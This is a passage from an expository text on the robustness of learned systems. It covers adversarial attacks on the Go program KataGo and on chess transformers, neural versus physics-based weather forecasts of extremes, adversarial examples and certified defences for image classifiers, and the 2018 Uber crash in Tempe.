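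They also compared the network's activations. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of activations covering the board) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on loops. The difference disappeared when the loop was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. These channels are clearly connected to the error, but they may not be its source, because the two versions of KataGo begin to diverge several layers earlier. Comparing activations also does not show what would happen if someone changed them.

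Wu has suggested that information about liberties may pass from stone to stone through the network's layers and travel around the loop, without the network detecting that it has returned to a stone already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The written routine avoids this mistake by marking the stones it has already counted. Wu's explanation fits the results, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiments do not trace the counting itself.

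KataGo's inputs include exact liberty counts only for groups with three or fewer liberties, so the counts may come too late to prevent such an error. In 25 games that KataGo lost with 10 million visits per move, the capture was still about eight moves away, on average, at the last point where KataGo could have won.

More search makes KataGo less vulnerable but does not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper search sets traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, even a billion visits led to a losing move. The search depends on the network both to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network rates a doomed group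 as safe, moves that would rescue it seem unnecessary, and the search spends few visits on them.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu tried to correct the error by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with loops, many of which he had chosen by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits of search per move.

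In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines neighbouring points, while a transformer's attention can connect distant points directly.

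| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loops, December 2023 network | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on loops, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on loops, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
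| Transformer | Loop on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which involves no loop, KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but it can't because that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. Wu added examples of it and of the retrained loop attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost to a new loop attack. Training the new attacker took about 9% as much computing power as training the network it beat.

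The nine rounds produced a network that reliably beat every adversary it had trained against but lost to the next one. The training did make attacks harder. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defended network used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The training also seems to have weakened the network's ordinary play, since it lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it started from.

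The transformer was a test of Wu's proposal that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones. It was weaker than KataGo but played at about the level of top professionals with enough search. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines convolution with a transformer, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which was more robust on positions with loops but still vulnerable.

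The researchers suspect that self-play causes this weakness. Loops are rare in normal games, and a program that plays only against copies of itself never meets an opponent that sets out to exploit them. The researchers found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

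These win rates apply to networks up to May 2024. The KataGo project has continued since then and released a new version of its software in June 2025, so current networks may be more robust.

### Illegal moves in chess

Checking whether a chess move is legal is much easier than judging whether a group in Go is safe. A program tracks the board, checks how the piece may move and makes sure the move doesn't leave the player's own king under attack. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) examined whether transformers learn these rules from game records alone. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million weights each, and defined a model as sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

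On ordinary test games, the models with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 models was sound. The most successful attack played White and, at each turn, chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games.

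A model trained on 16 million games between people seemed much more robust. The attack succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that began with openings from the training data, but in 86% of games that began with each side making 30 random legal moves. The model had apparently learned which moves people play in familiar positions better than it had learned the rules.

The model's activations did contain information about the board. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple classifier to read the position of every piece from them. In another of their attacks, about four out of five of the model's illegal moves were also illegal on the board the classifier read. The information needed to reject these moves was usually present, but it seems to have had little influence on the model's choice.

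These models are small, and the results do not show how often a large language model would break the rules. In practice, a conventional program can easily prevent illegal moves by discarding them before the network's choice takes effect, as KataGo's own code does for Go. This works because the rules define legality exactly and a program can check it quickly. Except in special cases, nobody has a comparably quick test for whether a large group in Go is safe.

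### Average strength and the worst case

Let W(o) be a program's chance of winning against an opponent o, and D(o) the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

average performance = Σ D(o) · W(o), worst case = the lowest W(o) for any opponent.

At 4,096 visits, KataGo's win rate W is close to 1 against people who play normally and 0.027 against the adversary. Before the attack, nobody played like the adversary, so the weakness had almost no effect on KataGo's average win rate. People had used the program to practise and analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the flaw. More ordinary games probably would not have revealed it. Image classifiers show a similar gap in performance between ordinary pictures and pictures altered to fool them.

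A successful attack shows that a program's worst case is at least that bad, but the program may still be unsafe if an attack fails. The nine-round defence, for example, held against all the earlier adversaries but failed against the next one.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but their results make it hard to argue that high average strength alone makes a program robust. Yet Go should be a favourable setting for robustness, because the program is far stronger than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training consists of games against an opponent that is trying to win. Idealised forms of self-play also provably converge to a strategy nobody can exploit.

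One correct reply is that human players have blind spots too. The comparison is also not entirely fair to KataGo, since nobody can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of a person to look for weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a standard that allows for human error. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game chooses moments at which a person of ordinary skill, without the benefit of hindsight, takes over from the program. The program fails if that person would consistently do substantially better.

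All the Go programs tested failed. Even an amateur facing the loop attacks would almost always see that the small group inside the loop has few liberties and capture it first. A person who loses this way can avoid the trap in the next game, but KataGo's weights stay the same until its developers release a new network.

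## Weather forecasts and physical simulation

The atmosphere can produce conditions unlike any in a neural weather model's training data, even though no opponent is looking for the model's weaknesses. Conventional software is very good at forecasting, and networks have competed with it seriously only since about 2022. There is already plenty of evidence on how the two compare, because forecasters learn within days whether they were right.

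### Stepping the equations forward

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. The program uses physical equations to calculate how these quantities will change over the next few minutes, updates every box, and repeats the process until it reaches the time being forecast.

One of the simplest processes is wind carrying warm or cold air along. In one dimension the equation is ∂T/∂t = −u · ∂T/∂x, and a program can approximate it as

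Tᵢ(new) = Tᵢ − (u · Δt/Δx) · (Tᵢ − Tᵢ₋₁),

where Tᵢ is the temperature in box i, u the wind speed, Δx the width of a box and Δt the time step. With a wind of 10 metres per second, boxes 9 km wide and a step of 450 seconds, u · Δt/Δx is 0.5. If the box is at 20°C and its upwind neighbour at 16°C, the new temperature is 18°C, because the wind has replaced half of the air in the box.

Real models use more accurate schemes in three dimensions, and approximate formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud. Halving the width of the boxes gives four times as many of them and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation grows about eightfold.

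The usual standard of comparison is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). According to *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, the two main IFS products as of 2022 were HRES, a single forecast on a 9 km grid for up to 10 days, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts on an 18 km grid for up to 15 days. The forecasts in an ensemble start from slightly different states because small errors in the starting state grow with time. If 15 of the 50 predict rain in London on Friday, the forecast probability of rain is 30%.

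Each forecast starts from an analysis, a best estimate of the current weather that combines recent observations with an earlier short forecast. ECMWF has applied the same procedure to past decades to produce a consistent record called ERA5.

### Learning the next step from past weather

A learned weather model replaces the equations with a network M that has weights θ:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ).

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and Δt is typically six hours. Each training example pairs a state from ERA5 with the state six hours later. A ten-day forecast takes 40 runs, and each run after the first uses the previous output as its input, as a language model does with its tokens.

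ECMWF has built such a model itself. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, describe it as a transformer between two graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points on the globe. ECMWF trained it first on ERA5 and then on its own more recent operational analyses. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it became operational on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside the IFS, with the same round-the-clock support. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that an ensemble version with 51 members followed in July 2025. It also reports that a ten-day forecast takes minutes on graphics processors and uses about a thousandth of the energy a conventional system does.

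The best-known scores come from Google's models. *GraphCast* (2022) reported ten-day forecasts that took under a minute to produce and beat the best conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported an ensemble of 15-day forecasts that took 8 minutes to produce and beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

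These networks still depend on conventional software. Most of today's learned models cannot run without a starting analysis from ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, and ERA5 itself comes from an older version of that system. Models that forecast directly from observations have begun to appear.

### A storm that could hit either of two towns

GraphCast and the original version of ECMWF's model train on squared error, which has a side effect. Suppose a storm will bring 40 mm of rain to either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. If the model forecasts f millimetres for A, its expected squared error there is

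½(40 − f)² + ½(0 − f)².

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and none on the other. For each town, the expected squared error is 800 if the forecast is 40 mm or 0 mm, but only 400 if it is 20 mm. The best forecast under this measure is therefore 20 mm in both towns, although that outcome is impossible. If the authorities issue flood warnings at 30 mm, neither town gets one. In general, expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. That average falls as the number of towns the storm could hit rises, so a storm equally likely to hit any one of ten towns would appear as 4 mm in each.

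GenCast, a diffusion model, avoids this by drawing samples. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that GenCast generates each new state by repeatedly removing noise, based on the two previous states. Different random noise produces different forecasts. In the example, about half of the ensemble members would have 40 mm in A and the rest 40 mm in B, and each would be a possible outcome.

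Google's newer WeatherNext 2 uses a different method, called a functional generative network. Its training minimises the continuous ranked probability score, which for an observed value y is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E means the average. For town A, a forecast of exactly 20 mm scores 20 whether or not the storm hits. Forecasting exactly 40 mm scores 0 or 40, which is also 20 on average. An ensemble with half its members at 40 and half at 0 scores 20 − 10 = 10 in either case, so training now favours keeping both possibilities (lower scores are better).

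The score is calculated separately for each place, so it would not penalise an ensemble in which some members put the storm in both towns at once. WeatherNext 2 therefore adds randomness to the network's weights instead of to individual points on the map. Each random draw changes the forecast across the whole globe, which encourages consistent weather within each member.

### Forecasting records

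In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned models can forecast values outside their training data. For each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can count many times because it can break records in neighbouring cells.

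The comparison covered HRES, GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far in advance a forecast is made), and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft cap. HRES's errors grew much less.

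Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the equations in physics-based models. These describe how air and heat move, and they apply even at temperatures nobody has recorded yet, whereas a network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns. In a press release from KIT (2026), the Karlsruhe institute involved in the study, co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

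Testing only on days when a record occurred can be misleading, because a model that predicted record heat every day would do well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and looked separately at cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still performed better.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair in another way. Its learned models were trained on squared error, so they forecast an average, while HRES is a single physical simulation that can reach extreme values. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles with ensembles, using heat records over land in 2022. They scored the forecast probability p of a record with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise. A forecast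 of 30% scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction in the second row adjusts the average and spread of the IFS ensemble in each cell, using a few coefficients fitted to earlier forecasts. Many weather services make similar corrections. With this correction, the IFS missed about as few records as the networks did, but it predicted records almost 40% more often than they occurred. The number of records WeatherNext 2 predicted was within about 3% of the actual number.

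During the European heatwave of July 2022, all 50 members of ECMWF's IFS ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London on 19 July, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned models, particularly GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that ECMWF's analysis later showed.

The results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analysis for 2022 contains 795,818 heat records by this definition and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the two learned models lost most of their advantage, and the IFS predicted records better at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models improved the Brier score for records by 7% to 19%, but 50–52% of the station records were hotter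 than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

Averaging probably explains only part of what Zhang and colleagues found. The gap between HRES and the learned models was largest at short lead times, when there is the least uncertainty to average over. Wessel and colleagues report that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble mean for more than 80% of heat records. If HRES differed from the mean only by chance, it would be higher only about half the time, even on record days. HRES probably had another advantage, such as its finer grid.

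Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to struggle with record-breaking weather too, since they train on the same past weather. But when Wessel and colleagues tested such models on heat in 2022, the models did better than the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues accept that networks may still have trouble extrapolating, and they did not test cold or wind. ECMWF has also moved its ensemble to a finer grid since 2022. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models as well.

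### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Records in a single cell may resemble weather that the network has seen elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled for this by removing every training state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that needs relatively little compute to train. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so the limit excludes roughly Categories 3 to 5.

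Removing the strong cyclones cut the training data by a quarter, so the researchers made a control set that was equally small but kept every strong cyclone. Two other sets left out strong cyclones from a single region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. With the full data, this made five training sets, and the researchers trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, and ran each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

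The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the forecast started when the cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Someone who relied on them would have prepared for a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming. Yet they forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other networks, so the usual scores did not show the problem.

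The networks trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better there, often forecasting pressures well below 970. They had apparently learned from storms in other oceans. All the training sets also included low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. A network seems to need examples of the same process, but not necessarily from the same place. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast forecast well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this kind of transfer between regions.

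Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a physical relationship. Well above the surface, the wind V at distance r from a cyclone's centre approximately satisfies

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where the left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side contains the outward effects of the air's rotation around the storm and of the Earth's rotation. The ERA5 cyclones satisfied this, but within about 200 km of the centre FourCastNet's did not, whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones. The missing balance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failed forecasts. A numerical model keeps such quantities consistent because it calculates them from the same equations. In *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models*, which examined storms that hit the UK in February 2020, errors in physically linked quantities were also less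 closely related in GraphCast and Pangu-Weather than in the IFS.

Newer models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the method behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a storm's location than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. The method still underestimated peak winds, as GenCast did, while the IFS was closer to ECMWF's analysis. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat numerical models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on rare sharp turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

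The weak winds come partly from the training data, because a grid with cells 28 km wide cannot represent the narrow ring of strongest wind. A team from Google DeepMind, the US National Hurricane Center and other institutions added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training of a model called WeatherNext Cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day position forecasts had an average error of 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also forecast wind speed more accurately than HAFS, the US weather agency's specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Google has published the WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts in real time since June 2025.

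This solves the practical problem for storms of familiar strength, but it does not overturn the result from Sun and colleagues, because WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on strong cyclones. To repeat their test, someone would have to remove those storms from the training data and retrain the model. Training one copy of FourCastNet took about a week on four graphics processors, and newer models take more computing power to train.

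### Speed-ups against slow solvers

Engineers simulate many other fluids, from air around a wing to water in a pipe, and researchers have trained networks to do this faster too. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers published up to April 2023 that compared such a network with a conventional solver on speed or the amount of computation needed. The network did better in 76 of them, but McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 had used a weak baseline, meaning a weak conventional method as the comparison.

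They looked for two faults. The first is comparing speed at different levels of accuracy. Researchers often generate training data with a slow, very precise solver, train a less precise network on it and report how much faster the network is. But the solver can also run faster at lower precision. For example, doubling the width of its boxes can make it eight times faster. The second is comparing the network with an inefficient solver when a much faster one exists for the same equation.

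McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and the conventional solver outperformed the network in seven. Li and colleagues had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a 64-by-64 grid. A solver that describes the flow within each cell by a polynomial needed only a 7-by-7 grid, and the network was just 7 times faster than that solver. A network that Kochkov and colleagues had reported as 80 times faster was slightly slower than the better baseline, a result that agreed with another group's separate reproduction. One that Tang and colleagues had reported as up to 12 times faster was at least 35 times slower.

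Unfavourable results also seem to go unreported. Only 4 of the 82 papers reported that their network did worse than the conventional solver. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 favourable papers with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed networks, a method that researchers already knew to be much slower than standard solvers. Of the favourable papers, 80% mentioned efficiency relative to standard solvers in their abstracts, compared with 8% of the papers on physics-informed networks. McGreivy and Hakim regard this as strong evidence of selective reporting, but not as proof.

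The review excluded weather models, and its main criticisms don't apply to them. Their developers compare them with ECMWF's operational forecasts, a strong baseline, and the best networks are more accurate on average as well as faster. The speed ratios partly reflect a difference in resolution. HRES's 9 km grid is about three times finer than GraphCast's, and by the eightfold rule a conventional model on GraphCast's grid would need roughly 30 times less computing than HRES. It would also be less accurate, so the comparison has to include both speed and accuracy. The ratios usually leave out the computing needed for training and for producing ERA5, although developers can spread this over many forecasts.

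Weather researchers have also published failures, which researchers in fluid simulation rarely did. Zhang and colleagues could run their test because a public archive holds past forecasts from several models. Sun and colleagues needed FourCastNet's published code, because they had to retrain the model. Physics World reports that some of the newest weather models belong to large technology companies and are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat Sun and colleagues' experiment on them.

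## Recognising what is in front of a car

Nobody has written a conventional program that recognises pedestrians in camera images nearly as well as a network does, so self-driving cars rely on networks to find the people and vehicles around them. In weather forecasting, by contrast, learned models compete with equations that already forecast well.

### ImageNet and hand-designed features

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest began in 2010 with about 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories. The contest's main measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

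The early entries relied on features that people had designed, and training mainly determined how much each one counted. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes systems that used SIFT features, which record the directions in which brightness changes in a small patch of the image. The systems combined these into a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector and passed it to a trained linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per category.

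In 2012, a convolutional network now called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A version trained on extra images reached 15.3%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes a network with 60 million weights that took raw pixel colours as input and learned its own features. The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. A trained person gets about 5% wrong.

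### Changes too small to see

These scores are averages over ordinary photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network f give a chosen wrong label l:

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

They found a suitable change for every image they tried. AlexNet labelled altered photographs of various subjects as ostriches, although the alterations were almost invisible. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file.

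Random changes of this size have almost no effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

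Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a single weighted sum. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker raises each input by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the sum in the same direction, and the total shift is

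1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be only about 0.03. When the attacker chooses them deliberately, the shift is n · ε · m, where n is the number of inputs, ε the change to each and m the average size of the weights. This shift grows with the number of inputs even if each change stays the same size, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

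A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, but the same idea gives a fast attack. Training changes the weights to lower the loss L. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).

One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of images of handwritten digits after a change of 0.25 per pixel, which left the digits easy to read. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for the same attack on ImageNet photographs.

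The attack works well, but this explanation is incomplete, because the network usually does not behave like one weighted sum all the way from the original image to the altered one. A network built from ReLU units is exactly linear within each of many small regions of possible inputs, and its slope changes at the boundaries between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these boundaries and found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different regions. The line from the original to the altered version also crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction.

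Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different account in 2019, arguing that adversarial examples arise from real patterns in the data rather than faults in the network. They altered photographs so that a network mistook dogs for cats, for example, and then labelled the altered photographs as cats. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures still recognised many cats in unaltered photographs. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in photographs of cats, although people don't notice them. On this account, networks use such patterns because training rewards them for using any pattern that predicts the label. This would also explain why the same alteration fools several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns.

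An attacker normally can't edit the pictures a car's camera takes, so they would have to alter the object itself. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues did this in 2018 by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in most frames of a video filmed from a moving car. They had trained this classifier for research, so the experiment did not show that a commercial car would drive past the sign. Many self-driving cars also carry a detailed map of signs and traffic lights that would contradict such a reading, though the map would not show a person stepping into the road.

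### Defences and what they guarantee

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used the loss

½ · L(x) + ½ · L(x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)),

so that every round included new alterations aimed at the current version of the network. The error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left it at 86% to 90%. When the improved network did make a mistake on an altered image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

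This result covers an attack that takes one step in one direction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that such an attack doesn't necessarily find the least visible change that works. Researchers have since trained networks against attacks that take many small steps. On CIFAR-10, a common test with small pictures in ten categories, the best networks in 2024 classified about 74% of images correctly when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and more than 90% when there was no attack.

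Such a figure holds only for the attacks that someone has tried, as the Go programs that lost to newly trained opponents illustrate. A certified defence instead guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise of strength σ to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change smaller than

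R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. (The program has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee itself holds only with a stated confidence.)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so a change of size 0.64 spread evenly across them alters each by less than half a brightness step. A small sticker that alters 100 pixels by half the brightness range makes a change of size about 8.7, far outside the guarantee. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified correct answers for 71% of ImageNet test images against changes of size up to 0.5. Proofs about very small networks can cover much more. Even a perfect certificate would show only that the answer stays the same near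 one image, not that the answer is right or that the network will recognise a pedestrian in another image.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no sign of an attack on the car's software. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from data the car recorded. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling in the right lane at about 44 mph.

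| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
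| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The board doesn't describe the classifier's design, though it notes that such systems rely on machine learning. This part of the failure probably came from learned perception. Developers expect this kind of error, especially at night and when a person and a bicycle are so close together.

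Errors in classification didn't have to be fatal, because the sensors kept measuring where she was. A program can estimate an object's velocity as

v = (position now − earlier position) / time between them.

Someone 5 metres from the car's lane who walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second will reach it in about 3.6 seconds, whether the software labels them "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "unknown object". But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It then had only one position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity.

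Other rules relied on assumptions about how objects would move. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only after tracking them as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers had occasionally encountered people crossing there between junctions.

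The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the software didn't warn the driver when the delay began.

After the delay, a second rule allowed the software to brake at its maximum of 7 metres per second squared only if that would prevent the collision. At that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph, but the woman was only about 22 metres away when the delay began. The software therefore sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

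All these rules worked as Uber had designed them. Like Java's faulty midpoint calculation, they were conventional code that engineers could find and change, but here the mistake was in the specification. When an object's label changed, the rule about earlier positions treated it as a new object. That would be reasonable only if the classifier rarely relabelled the same object.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

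The driver was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

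Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to account for people crossing the road anywhere, and to brake without the delay even if a collision is unavoidable. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because this version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much the changes to the rules would have helped on their own.

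### How many miles are enough

Once engineers know that a driving system should allow for someone crossing between junctions, they can make that a requirement, but they can't list every situation in advance or define a pedestrian precisely enough to prove that a network will recognise one. The overall case for safety therefore rests largely on statistical evidence.

Suppose a car has accidents of some kind at an average rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of none in N miles is

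P(0) = e^(−λN).

If the accident rate λ were 3/N per mile, the probability of driving N miles without an accident would be e⁻³, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make this even less likely. So after N miles without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N.

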